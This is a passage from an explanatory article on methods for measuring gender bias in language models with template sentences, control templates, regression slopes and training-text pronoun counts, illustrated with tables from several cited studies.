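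We shouldn't expect the raw probabilities to stay the same when a template's wording changes. If past-tense sentences in the training text are more often about men, a well-trained model should give "he" a higher probability in them.

Comparisons between test words should hold when a template is reworded. If "nurse" leans more female than "engineer" in one template, it should also lean more female in another that links the person with the job in the same way. The rewording must therefore preserve the test word's sense and keep the gender word and test word referring to the same person. For example, "clean" probably refers to washing in "My mother is clean", but it refers to character in "My mother has a clean personality".

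Researchers can also use rewording to measure how much of an apparent gender effect is just sensitivity to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical questions to the language model DeepSeek-R1. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, but paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%. They argue that a gender effect should count only if it exceeds the effect of a harmless paraphrase, preferably one that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied this rule to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

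The proportion of changed answers is a crude measure because it doesn't show the direction of the changes. A gender swap that always pushed answers one way could change as many answers as a paraphrase that pushed them at random. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured direction, and found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. The equivalent check for a template test is whether the gap between nurses and engineers is larger than its variation across wordings.

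### Tense and negation

The past tense had a similar effect in a separate study. *Exploring the Effects of Negation and Grammatical Tense on Bias Probes* (Touileb, 2022) tested four English and four Norwegian models on 353 occupations with a clear gender imbalance in Norwegian statistics. The basic template was "[pronoun] works as a/an [occupation]". Touileb recorded which pronoun was more probable, without subtracting a prior, then changed the tense or added "not". For the English models, the table shows the share of occupations whose more probable pronoun changed, and how many of those changes were towards "he".

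| Model | "works" to "worked" | Towards "he" | "works" to "does not work" | Towards "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 8.4% | 100% | 6.6% | 96% |
| BERT, larger | 17.0% | 100% | 14.1% | 94% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 9.5% | 94% | 17.3% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 7.2% | 92% | 15.3% | 74% |

Three of the Norwegian models also shifted towards the male pronoun in the past tense, by up to a third of all occupations. Only the largest Norwegian model shifted the other way. Touileb suggests that past-tense sentences may reflect how genders and jobs used to be connected. They may also be about men more often, whatever the job.

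The future tense had no consistent effect. In the smaller BERT, "will work as" changed the pronoun for 10 occupations, 8 of them towards "she", while "is going to work as" changed it for 14, 12 of them towards "he". Touileb recommends combining results from several tenses.

Touileb concludes that negation has little effect, but in the English models it changed slightly more occupations on average than the past tense did (13% against 11%). Nearly all the changes from negation were towards "he". If "not" reversed the link between a job and a gender, most should have been towards "she", because three of the four English models preferred "he" for most occupations to begin with.

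This doesn't necessarily mean the models ignore "not". People usually deny only what someone might otherwise assume, so a text that says somebody isn't a nurse may well be about a woman. Either way, a fill-in score reflects which words tend to appear in the same sentences, whether or not those sentences say the person has the job.

### Choosing templates by what fits the gap

If templates give different results, researchers need some way to choose among them. Cimitan, Alves Pinto and Geierhos (2024), in *Curation of Benchmark Templates for Measuring Gender Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, propose an automatic filter. It works as follows:

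1. Take a sentence that mentions a person and replace the name with [MASK].
2. Ask BERT for the most likely word in the gap.
3. Check whether this word is on a list of words for people, such as "he", "she", "someone" and "woman".
4. If it is, classify the template as person-related. Otherwise, classify it as non-person-related.

They tested the filter on software that finds names in text, which they built by training BERT further in English and German. They chose 75 templates of each type in each language from Wikipedia sentences and inserted 685 female and 685 male first names into every template, which made 411,000 sentences. For each template, they compared the shares of female and male names that the software missed.

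The software missed more female names in 271 of the 300 templates and more male names in 20. The gap between the genders was significantly larger with the non-person-related templates in both languages, probably because the software can recognise a name from context alone when a sentence is obviously about a person. In other sentences it depends more on the name itself, so a weakness with female names has more effect. The non-person-related templates were also longer, averaging 19 words in English compared with 15 for the others, and harder to read, so their difficulty may explain part of the difference.

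Cimitan and colleagues call the non-person-related templates appropriate for detecting bias, and leave open whether their method works for other tasks. The method probably doesn't transfer directly to stereotype tests. Its filter would reject "[MASK] is a doctor" because BERT's top word is "He". But a test that compares "he" with "she" needs a blank where those words fit naturally. If both are very unlikely, their ratio can be large even though the model would almost never use either. Faber suspects that such tiny probabilities produced some of the extreme scores for BERTje. A stereotype test may therefore need the opposite filter, which keeps only templates where gender words get much of the probability.

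Keeping only the templates with the largest gaps helps a developer find faults in a program, but the average gap over those templates would overstate the gap in ordinary text.

### Treating templates and words as samples

Instead of looking for the best template, researchers can treat their templates as a sample from the many they could have written. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, do this with a *mixed-effects model*, a kind of regression that separates the effect of interest from variation between groups of measurements. Each measurement is the logarithm of a gender word's probability divided by its prior, as in the log probability bias score. In the notation of the statistical software R, the model is:

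association score ~ gender + (1 | template) + (1 | trait word)

weight = 1 / pseudo-perplexity of the sentence

Written out, each score is a sum:

score = baseline + b × gender + template effect + word effect + error

Here gender is 1 for male words and 0 for female ones, so *b*, which Shrestha and colleagues call the bias score, is the average male score minus the average female score. The template and word effects are *random effects*, which the model treats as draws from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, estimating how widely they vary. If "is known for" raises the scores of male and female words equally, the template effect accounts for the rise.

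The weights give more influence to sentences that the language model predicts well. *Pseudo-perplexity* measures how badly the model predicts the words of a sentence when each is hidden in turn, so a low value means a natural sentence. For the larger BERT, "She is a considerate person" has a value of 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" 13.8, so the first sentence gets almost eight times the weight. The problem that Kauf and Ivanova found with split words also affects these weights, so sentences with rare words may count for too much.

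The last step is to calculate the effect size R², the share of the variation in scores that gender explains. With thousands of sentences, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues therefore count a model as biased only if *b* is significant and R² is at least 0.01. They call values below 0.09 small, those from 0.09 to 0.25 medium, and those from 0.25 to 0.64 large.

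They first repeated two earlier studies with this method: Bartl and colleagues' test of 60 professions, and Limisiewicz and Mareček's 2022 study of 104 gender-neutral nouns, such as "chef", "programmer", "victim" and "patient".

| Test words | Original bias score | Mixed-effects bias score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| professions, mostly women | −1.18 | −0.83 | 0.24 |
| professions, mostly men | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
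| professions, about half women | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 104 nouns | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Shrestha and colleagues describe their scores as close to the originals. Three rows are close, but the score for professions done mostly by women is 30% weaker. The weights are a likely cause, because random effects alone don't change the average much when every template contains the same words.

The 104 nouns show a statistically significant male lean, but the effect size is small. The balanced professions have almost the same bias score (0.41 against 0.40), but gender explains twice as much of the variation in their scores. Other differences between sentences matter more for the nouns.

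A small R² for a whole list doesn't rule out strong stereotypes about individual words. If we pooled Bartl and colleagues' mostly male and mostly female professions, their original scores would nearly cancel, averaging about −0.1. Gender would then explain almost nothing, and the statistical model would show no bias even though the list is full of stereotyped jobs. The statistical model works best when the test words have already been sorted into groups that should lean toward the same gender.

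Shrestha and colleagues then tested positive personality and character traits on seven masked language models. The larger RoBERTa favoured women on all nine groups of traits, with medium effects for two of them. When they added negative traits and reversed the sign of those traits' scores, most of the bias disappeared, with the score for extroversion going from −0.76 to −0.07. They suggest this is because sentences with negative traits are more common. But a general lean towards female words would produce the same result, since it would affect "kind" and "unkind" equally and cancel out once the sign of one was reversed. It would also match Seshadri and colleagues' finding that positive and negative traits lean the same way.

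### What averaging repairs and what it leaves in place

Averaging over templates reduces errors that differ between templates. If the difference between male and female scores varies across templates with a standard deviation of 1, a single template will typically be off by about 1, and an average of 25 independent templates by about 0.2. Fitting a mixed-effects model also avoids counting repeated sentences as independent evidence. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) uses one on 14,988 bias scores because the same prompts recur in six languages.

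The template effect in Shrestha and colleagues' model raises or lowers male and female scores together, so the model cannot represent a template that favours one gender. Suppose male words score 0.4 higher than female words in one template and 0.4 lower in another. The average difference is 0, and the model does not capture the difference between the templates. A *random slope*, written (gender | template), would let the gender difference vary by template, and would usually increase the uncertainty around *b*. Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of variation is substantial.

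Shrestha and colleagues' own data contain an example. Two of their six templates are plain, such as "my mother is cautious". The other four include the word "personality", as in "my father possesses a cautious personality". These are some of the bias scores for the larger BERT:

| Traits | Two plain templates | Four with "personality" | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| empathy | 2.49 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
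| order | 1.58 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| emotional stability | 2.50 | 0.28 | 1.01 |
| openness | 1.69 | −0.22 | 0.35 |

The plain templates show a clear male lean, while those containing "personality" show no bias by Shrestha and colleagues' criteria. The researchers added "personality" to clarify ambiguous words, but ambiguity can't explain much of the difference for empathy, where most of the words, such as "compassionate", already have one obvious meaning. The combined score depends on how many templates of each type the researchers happened to write. It would have been much higher with four plain templates and two of the others.

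Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the templates share. Shrestha and colleagues put all their templates in the present tense, so their average cannot show the shift towards men that Touileb found in the past tense. Adding more present-tense templates would make the average more precise, but it would not correct this error or show how much scores vary between training runs of the same model.

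Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, describe another shared flaw, using race as the example. American writers often mention that a president is Black but rarely that one is white, so "White president" is unusual. In tests that name the group explicitly, language models seemed to treat text about white people as negative more often than text about other groups. Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect the unusual wording caused this. The same could happen with gender in phrases like "male astrophysicist", which appears in CrowS-Pairs. Templates with "he" and "she" are less vulnerable because English writers use these pronouns routinely.

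In tests of newer chatbots, the wording can also make the purpose of the test obvious. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models chose different pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender, often switching to "they". Rewording can also change whether a model answers at all. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for bias about places. In one setting, reversing the rating scale raised its refusals to rate intelligence from 10% to 61%, so an average over the remaining answers would leave out most of the cases.

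## Which control templates separate a stereotype from a general preference for male words?

A good control template removes the reason to apply a stereotype and changes as little else as possible. In "[MASK] goes to a nurse", the missing word refers to a patient or a visitor, so a stereotype about nurses is no reason to prefer "she". If a model rates "he" far above "she" here, the likely cause is a general preference for male words.

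### The RobBERT study

Delobelle and colleagues used this kind of sentence as a control in 2020, when they tested RobBERT, their Dutch model trained on 6.6 billion words of web text. They used Dutch translations of the professions that Bolukbasi and colleagues' crowd workers had rated by gender. Where possible, they chose a form that covers both men and women, such as "advocaat" (lawyer) rather than the female "advocate".

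Each profession went into three templates. In two, the pronoun and the profession refer to the same person, as in "[MASK] is a zookeeper". In the control, "[MASK] goes to a [profession]", they refer to different people. The score was the rank of "he" minus the rank of "she", so a negative score means that "he" ranked higher. For example, if "he" is first and "she" is fourth, the score is −3.

In the control template, the rank difference did not correlate with the professions' gender ratings, and "he" ranked higher for every profession. In the other two templates, the difference correlated with the ratings, but "he" still ranked higher for every profession except "actrice" (actress), even for other professions with a gendered ending.

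A uniform male preference cannot produce this correlation, so the correlation is evidence that RobBERT links professions with genders. The control template provides evidence of a separate preference for "he". Delobelle and colleagues suspect that this preference is a coverage effect, but they did not check the training text, and a control template cannot show where a preference comes from.

The ratings came from Americans judging English words, so they may fit Dutch professions poorly. A poor fit would weaken the correlation in all three templates, so it doesn't explain why only the control showed no correlation.

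The use of ranks could explain this result, however, because ranks don't show the size of a preference. "He goes to a doctor" and "She goes to a doctor" are both ordinary sentences, so the two pronouns may well rank first and second for most professions, whatever their exact probabilities.

### Fitting a line to each template

The reasoning behind the RobBERT study becomes clearer as an equation. Let each profession have a gender rating from −1 (stereotypically female) to 1 (stereotypically male), and fit a straight line to the results from one template:

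log-odds = log (p(he) / p(she)) = a + b × gender rating

The intercept, *a*, is the log-odds for a profession with a neutral rating, so it measures the general male preference in that template. The slope, *b*, measures how much the log-odds rise as the rating becomes more male, which is the stereotype. The usual least-squares formulas are:

b = sum of (rating − average rating) × (log-odds − average log-odds) / sum of (rating − average rating)²

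a = average log-odds − b × average rating

Here is an invented model with *a* = 2 in both templates. The slope is 1.5 when the pronoun refers to the professional and 0 when it refers to someone else. Each percentage is the share of "he" when "he" and "she" are the only options.

| Profession | Rating | Log-odds, "[MASK] is a …" | "He", "[MASK] is a …" | "He", "[MASK] goes to a …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
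| nurse | −1 | 0.50 | 62% | 88% |
| librarian | −0.5 | 1.25 | 78% | 88% |
| baker | 0 | 2.00 | 88% | 88% |
| engineer | 0.5 | 2.75 | 94% | 88% |
| mechanic | 1 | 3.50 | 97% | 88% |

"He" is 7.4 times as likely as "she" for a baker and 1.6 times as likely for a nurse. "He" is therefore more likely for both occupations, but the stereotype is still strong because the odds of "he" over "she" are 4.5 times as high for the baker as for the nurse.

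The logarithm matters because percentages are compressed near 100%. In the table, baker and nurse differ by 26 percentage points and baker and mechanic by 9, although the odds change by the same factor in both cases. A line through the percentages would make the stereotype about nurses look much stronger than the one about mechanics.

Averages over professions lose the slope altogether. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) defines two such scores:

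skew = average of (p(male word) − p(female word))

neutrality = average of |p(male word) − p(female word)|

"He" is the more likely pronoun throughout the table, so skew and neutrality are equal. Both are 0.68 for "[MASK] is a …" and 0.76 for "[MASK] goes to a …". The first template reveals a strong stereotype, yet it scores lower on both measures.

The line's intercept is a fair measure of the general preference only if the middle of the rating scale is neutral. Random errors in the ratings also flatten the slope, which makes a stereotype look weaker than it is.

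### The same decomposition on LLaMA

Researchers have already fitted a line of this kind to the LLaMA models, which Meta built to predict the next word. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, used two ratings for each word from Bolukbasi and colleagues' data. One is the stereotype rating, and the other says how far the word is male or female by definition. A lifeguard, for example, has a stereotype rating of 0.6 and a definition rating of 0. Their equation is:

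p(he) − p(she) = stereotype slope × stereotype rating + definition slope × definition rating + intercept

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) repeated the calculation on later models, with prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because". The last row of the table is for a version of Llama 3 whose parameters they edited to remove stereotypes.

| Model | Stereotype slope | Definition slope | Intercept |
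|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.235 | 0.320 | 0.072 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 0.249 | 0.316 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3, edited | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.144 |

For a lifeguard, the smallest model's predicted lead for "he" is 0.6 × 0.235 + 0.072, or about 21 percentage points, of which 14 come from the stereotype. For a gender-neutral word with a stereotype rating of −1, "she" has a predicted lead of 16 points. LLaMA therefore has a general male preference, but a strong stereotype can overcome it, unlike in RobBERT. The line explains about half of the variation in the models' answers, so individual words can be far from it.

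The edited model shows why the three numbers should stay separate. The edit cut the stereotype slope by about three quarters, but it cut the definition slope by almost as much, so the model also became less likely to follow "king" with "he" and "queen" with "she". The general male preference grew by three quarters. The 2025 paper proposes a different edit that protects gender that is part of a word's definition. On the same model, that edit left a definition slope of 0.209, a stereotype slope of 0.140 and an intercept of 0.051.

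These slopes will be small for any prompt after which people rarely write a pronoun, however strong the stereotype is, because the difference between two probabilities cannot exceed their sum. Log-odds don't have this limit.

### Replacing or deleting the profession

Another control keeps the sentence but removes the profession. In "The person said that", a preference for "he" as the next word cannot come from a stereotype about a job, because the sentence contains no job title.

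In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) tried this on GPT-2, an early next-word prediction model. They put hundreds of professions into 17 templates, such as "The metalsmith said that", then replaced the profession with "person" or deleted it. The table shows the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she", ignoring which was higher.

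| GPT-2 version | Profession | "Person" | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilled | 0.173 | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| small | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.048 |
| medium | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.024 |
| large | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.059 |

With "person", 56% to 77% of the gap remained. Alnegheimish and colleagues conclude that the templates may mostly reveal the model's default behaviour rather than its associations with particular jobs. They found the same default when GPT-2 had no prompt, only the marker that starts a new text. Every version of the model gave male pronouns a higher probability than female ones.

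The experiment shows that most of the average gap exists without a profession, but the stereotypes could still be strong, because an average gap cannot measure them. In the invented example above, the model had a strong stereotype, yet replacing the professions with a neutral noun would increase the average gap from 0.68 to 0.76, if that noun behaved like a profession with a neutral rating. To measure stereotypes, Alnegheimish and colleagues would have needed to compare the professions with one another.

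Deleting the word is a weaker control than replacing it. "The said that" is ungrammatical, and a model may assign lower probabilities to pronouns after it. That would shrink the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" even if their ratio stayed the same.

When the templates contained professions, the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was 0.006 after "wanted that" and 0.040 after "desired that". Alnegheimish and colleagues explain the difference by calling "desired" the more powerful and masculine verb. But the ratio changed much less. On average, "he" was 2.0 times as likely as "she" after "wanted that" and 2.4 times as likely after "desired that". Most of the sevenfold difference in the gap probably arose because both pronouns are less likely after "wanted that".

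Even so, the ratio varied from 1.5 after "cried because" to 4.0 after "drove because". The general preference for male words therefore depends on both the model and the template. A neutral noun is a useful control only in the same template as the professions, since the ratio for "The person drove because" is weak evidence of the general preference in "The nurse cried because".

Alnegheimish and colleagues recommend longer prompts based on Wikipedia, such as "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where". With these prompts, the average gap was only 0.038 to 0.060. Replacing the profession with "person" left the gap unchanged in the medium model and raised it from 0.038 to 0.050 in the large one. But this is not a proper control, because the rest of the sentence still describes a silversmith's work.

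Masked language models have a similar default. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues replaced the occupations in WinoBias sentences with "person" and had BERT predict the hidden pronoun. It predicted "she" in only 12% to 16% of the sentences, depending on whether the person came across as competent, incompetent or neither.

### How neutral is "person"?

A neutral noun can have a gender association too. In a collection of more than 630 billion English words, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) found that "person" and "people" occur in contexts more like those of words for men than those of words for women (*Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*).

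The same preference for male words appears when a model fills a gap in a sentence. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) hid "person" and "people" in two collections of fiction and had a model suggest replacements. The model usually suggested a neutral word, but when it suggested a gendered one, it was male about twice as often as female. In the science fiction collection, male suggestions were most typical of sentences about inventing things or groups doing physical work with equipment. In one sentence about people in cardboard masks holding mine detectors, the model gave "men" a probability of 83%.

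If "he" scores higher than "she" in "[MASK] is a person", a stereotype about a profession isn't the cause, but the word "person" itself could be. Using several neutral nouns makes the result depend less on any one of them, but the other words in the sentence still influence it. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025), which concerns associations with verbs and objects, replaced occupations with "someone". The bias became smaller and changed direction but did not disappear.

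### Invented professions

An invented profession such as "blorater" works grammatically as a job title but does not appear in the training text, so a model that prefers "he" in "[MASK] is a blorater" cannot have learned that preference from sentences about bloraters. A researcher can compare this preference with the intercept from the real professions. If the two agree, a neutral rating on the crowd workers' scale is probably neutral for the model too. If "he" leads by more for invented professions than for "person", the model may associate having any job with being male.

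*Is She Even Relevant?* proposes using invented Dutch job titles to study grammatical gender without stereotypes about real jobs. For example, "blorateur" and "bloratrice" would differ only in their male and female endings. Such words could still carry stereotypes in a model like BERT, which splits rare words into pieces, because a piece such as "-ateur" also occurs in real job titles. The paper's claim that the words are guaranteed to be free of stereotypes is therefore too optimistic. Averaging over many invented words with different endings would reduce this problem.

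### Words that are gendered by definition

The controls so far check whether a model wrongly prefers "he", but it is just as important to check that the model can choose "she". In "[MASK] is an actress", the answer should be "she" because an actress is a woman by definition. If the model still prefers "he", then its choice of "he" for nurses is little evidence of a stereotype, because the test may be unable to produce any other result.

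RobBERT passes this check for "actrice" but not for other words with a gendered ending. Apparently, either its preference for the male pronoun is strong enough to override grammatical evidence, or it makes little use of the endings. Alnegheimish and colleagues removed words like "actress" from their data, which makes sense for measuring stereotypes but left their experiment without this check.

As a control, De Vassimon Manela and colleagues replaced the occupations in WinoBias with "Alice" and "Bob", so that each hidden pronoun had a correct answer. The table shows the F1 scores for sentences in which the grammar makes it fairly clear whom the pronoun refers to.

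| Model | Male pronouns | Female pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| DistilBERT | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| ALBERT, second-smallest | 19.2% | 68.6% |

BERT can clearly use "she" for a female name. The ALBERT model cannot do the task, since its scores mean that it answers "she" almost every time. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues excluded such models from the rest of the study. The check needs words of both genders, because a researcher who tried only "Alice" would have thought that ALBERT was doing reasonably well.

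BERT preferred male pronouns much more strongly when the sentences contained occupations instead of names. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues infer that the occupations push the model towards "he", but BERT also chose "he" for at least 84% of the sentences that used "person" instead of an occupation. This suggests that BERT simply defaults to "he" when nothing in the sentence indicates a gender.

*Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) found such a default inside an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The raw score for each vocabulary entry, before softmax, includes a constant that doesn't depend on the input. This constant was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", and the difference of 1.66 multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about 5.3 in every sentence. The difference is almost literally the intercept in the equation above,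 though other parts of the network also add to the default.

They then compared gendered nouns with stereotyped jobs in sentences about two people, such as "The father likes the woman, because". Each figure is the share of sentences in which the model preferred "he" as the next word.

| People in the sentence | Gendered nouns, such as "father" and "bride" | Stereotyped jobs, such as "doctor" and "nurse" |
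|---|---|---|
| both male | 100% | 100% |
| first male, second female | 58.6% | 94.6% |
| first female, second male | 37.0% | 88.8% |
| both female | 1.2% | 84.6% |

In this real model, "he" usually wins even for nurses and housekeepers. The left column shows that the template doesn't prevent "she" from winning. The right column still shows a trace of the stereotype, since "he" wins less often when both jobs are stereotypically female. Counting winners probably understates the stereotype, as in the invented example.

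Jumelet and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about coverage effects. Their model defaulted to singular verbs too, even though the plural forms in their test were over five times as frequent in its training text.

### Does another person's profession really have no effect?

The RobBERT control assumes that the profession of one person should not affect the pronoun for another. A study from October 2026 gives reason to doubt that models behave this way. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested nine generative models, including versions of LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They collected 124 concepts with a stereotyped gender, among them occupations, shops, sports and school subjects, and used each in two conditions:

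- In the direct condition, the person engages with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" or "Someone works as a nurse".
- In the indirect condition, the concept is only mentioned, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" or "Someone mentioned a friend working as a nurse".

The researchers then asked for the person's likely gender. Each prompt had a control without the concept, such as "Someone was walking down the street". In the indirect condition, mentioning a stereotypically female concept raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the shift towards the stereotype in the indirect condition was 73% as large as in the direct condition.

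Chen and colleagues also measured probabilities in four of the models. They read off the chance that the next word after the sentence would be a female or a male one, such as "She" or "He", and calculated:

shift = log (p(female) / p(male)) with the concept − log (p(female) / p(male)) with the control

With the sign reversed for male concepts, a positive shift always agrees with the stereotype, and a general male preference cancels out, as it does in a slope. The average shift was 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one, so 81% of it remained. Among individual models, this share ranged from 63% for Qwen to 92% for Mistral. In the indirect condition, 119 of the 124 concepts moved the odds towards the stereotype.

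Some of the indirect prompts are more related to the pronoun than they seem. After "Someone mentioned a friend working as a nurse", the next sentence could easily begin with "She" and be about the friend. The model would then be applying an ordinary stereotype to the nurse, but the researchers would count it as an effect on the speaker. Other prompts contain weak evidence about the person's gender. Advertisers choose their audiences, so someone who "saw an online ad for a cosmetics store" is more likely than average to be a woman.

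A separate experiment in the same paper avoids both problems. The prompt "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" gives no reason to connect Michael's food with koalas. Still, all nine models tended to give answers closer in meaning to the animal than they did without the first sentence. Four did so more often with two different names than with one. This effect doesn't involve gender, but it is good evidence that a word can influence how a model describes someone unrelated to that word.

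These results do not contradict the RobBERT study. Chen and colleagues did not test masked language models, and a direct question about gender may bring out associations that an ordinary sentence doesn't. RobBERT's control may also contain a slope that is not visible in the ranks. Touileb found that "does not work as" barely weakens the link between a job and a pronoun, which suggests that BERT, too, responds to words that merely occur together.

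A perfectly flat line would be wrong for some professions. More women than men go to midwives, so a well-trained model should raise the probability of "she" in "[MASK] goes to a midwife". The control therefore works best with relations that have little to do with the profession's clients, such as "[MASK] lives next to a [profession]".

If the control has a slope, researchers should not subtract its scores from those of the main template. Suppose the slope is 1.5 in "[MASK] is a [profession]" and 1.2 in the control, roughly the proportion Chen and colleagues found. Subtracting profession by profession would leave a slope of 0.3 and make a strong stereotype look weak. The 0.3 measures only how much more the profession matters when it belongs to the person the masked word refers to. The 1.2 is also a stereotyped association, and in real text it could lead software to guess a patient's gender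 from a mention of the nurse.

Even if the line for a control template has a slope, its intercept, the value at a neutral stereotype rating, still measures that template's general preference for male words. An average over the control sentences would measure this preference only if the list of professions was balanced between male and female stereotypes.

### A minimal set of controls

Four kinds of sentence are enough to separate the main explanations. Each should come in several wordings, and the main template and the different-person control should use the same list of professions.

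| Sentences | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition: "[MASK] is an actress", "[MASK] is a king" | "she" and "he" each win where they should | The test can detect gender. |
| | one pronoun wins for both | A flat line in the other templates is not evidence that stereotypes are absent. |
| No real profession: "[MASK] is a person", "[MASK] is a blorater" | "he" leads for most of the words | The model has a general male preference in this template. |
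| | "he" leads only for "person" | The word "person" may be responsible. |
| Same person: "[MASK] is a [profession]" | the line slopes towards the stereotype | The model links professions with genders, whichever pronoun wins. |
| | the line is flat but "he" leads | There is a general male preference and no sign of a stereotype. |
| Different people: "[MASK] lives next to a [profession]" | the line is flat | The link depends on whose profession it is. |
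| | the line is almost as steep | Mentioning the profession is enough to shift the pronoun. |

Researchers should start with the gendered words, because the other results are hard to interpret if the model gets these wrong. They should also report the combined probability of "he" and "she" for each template, which *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* uses to judge whether a template is natural. If this sum is 90% in the main template and 1% in a control, their results are not comparable.

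## Where does the preference for male words come from, and should a score remove it?

Male pronouns appear in nearly twice as many sentences as female ones in BERT's training text. Changing the pronouns in a model's training text changes its bias scores, but models trained on the same text can differ a good deal, so the text is only part of the explanation. Researchers disagree about whether a score should subtract the general male preference or count it as bias.

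### More men overall, or more men in a given job

Coverage effects can arise in two ways. Writers may mention men more often whatever the subject, which would make "he" more likely for every profession. They may also mention men more often when writing about a particular profession, which would make "he" more likely for that profession only.

In four collections of text, Tan and Celis counted the sentences with a male pronoun and those with a female one, then checked how many of each also mention a job that is mostly male or mostly female in US labour statistics. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, ELMo on the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, and GPT-2 on WebText, of which Tan and Celis had a sample of 250,000 documents. The table shows the number of sentences with a male pronoun for every sentence with a female one, calculated from their figures.

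| Text | All sentences | With a mostly male job | With a mostly female job | Male-job figure divided by female-job figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| BooksCorpus | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 Billion Word Benchmark | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| WebText sample | 3.1 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Overall, Wikipedia leans towards men much more than BooksCorpus does. But the contrast between mostly male and mostly female jobs is about the same in both, at 1.7 and 1.9. A collection of text can therefore have a large overall imbalance between men and women without an unusually strong link between jobs and gender.

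In all four collections, male pronouns are more common than female ones, even in sentences that mention a job held mostly by women. A model that matched Wikipedia's counts exactly would give "he" a higher probability than "she" for these jobs as a group. RobBERT's preference for "he" with almost every profession could have the same cause, but Delobelle and colleagues did not count the pronouns in its Dutch training text.

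These counts don't show whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse said he could go home", "he" may refer to a patient, so some of the male pronouns near jobs held mostly by women refer to someone other than the worker.

Biographies are one likely reason for the imbalance in Wikipedia. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues cite a 2016 study which found that only 15.5% of English Wikipedia biographies were about women. They believe the imbalance in BERT's training text is the main cause of its general preference for male words, though they did not test this by changing the text.

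### When is an imbalance a stereotype?

Suppose a collection of text has nine sentences about male engineers for every one about a female engineer. There are several possible reasons:

- 90% of engineers are men.
- Writers find male engineers more interesting.
- Writers assume that an engineer they know nothing about is a man.

Only the last of these is a stereotype in the ordinary sense, but all of them produce the same text. A model that matches the text will assign "he" a probability of 90% in each case, so we can't use any template score to distinguish them.

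Other data can help narrow down where the preference comes from. Labour statistics can show whether the training text exaggerates the share of men in a job, and counts from that text can show whether the model exaggerates what is in it. Neither shows what the people who wrote the text believed.

Separating a coverage effect from a stereotype therefore makes sense only when the coverage effect applies to all professions. An excess of men across all subjects raises the probability of "he" for every profession, so researchers can detect it by comparing professions. Within a single profession, uneven coverage is how a model acquires a stereotype, and researchers cannot separate the two by examining the model.

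### Changing the training text

Researchers can test whether coverage causes a preference by changing the text and retraining the model, but what they learn depends on the change. The table shows how three possible changes would affect Tan and Celis's counts for Wikipedia, excluding sentences that contain pronouns of both genders. Each figure is again the number of sentences with a male pronoun for every sentence with a female one.

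| Change | All sentences | With a mostly male job | With a mostly female job |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| delete a random 70% of the sentences with male pronouns | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| swap the gender of the pronouns in a random half of all sentences | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| replace every male pronoun with a female one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random deletion would be the best test of the general preference, because it removes the overall imbalance but keeps the contrast between jobs. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues did this for static word vectors. The two retraining experiments below swapped or replaced pronouns instead, which changes both the overall imbalance and the contrast between jobs.

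In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the smaller version of BERT 25 times on Wikipedia and BooksCorpus. The runs differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the training text. After two million training steps, the researchers trained each model for another 50,000 steps on text in which a program had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text.

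To measure bias, one study trained a small program to decide from BERT's vectors whether a pronoun refers to a particular person. The researchers ran the program on Winogender, a set of template sentences about 60 occupations, and calculated how strongly the gender lean of its decisions for each occupation correlated with US labour statistics.

| Training text | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| original | 0.42 |
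| original, then 50,000 steps with swapped pronouns | 0.26 |
| swapped pronouns from the beginning | 0.19 |

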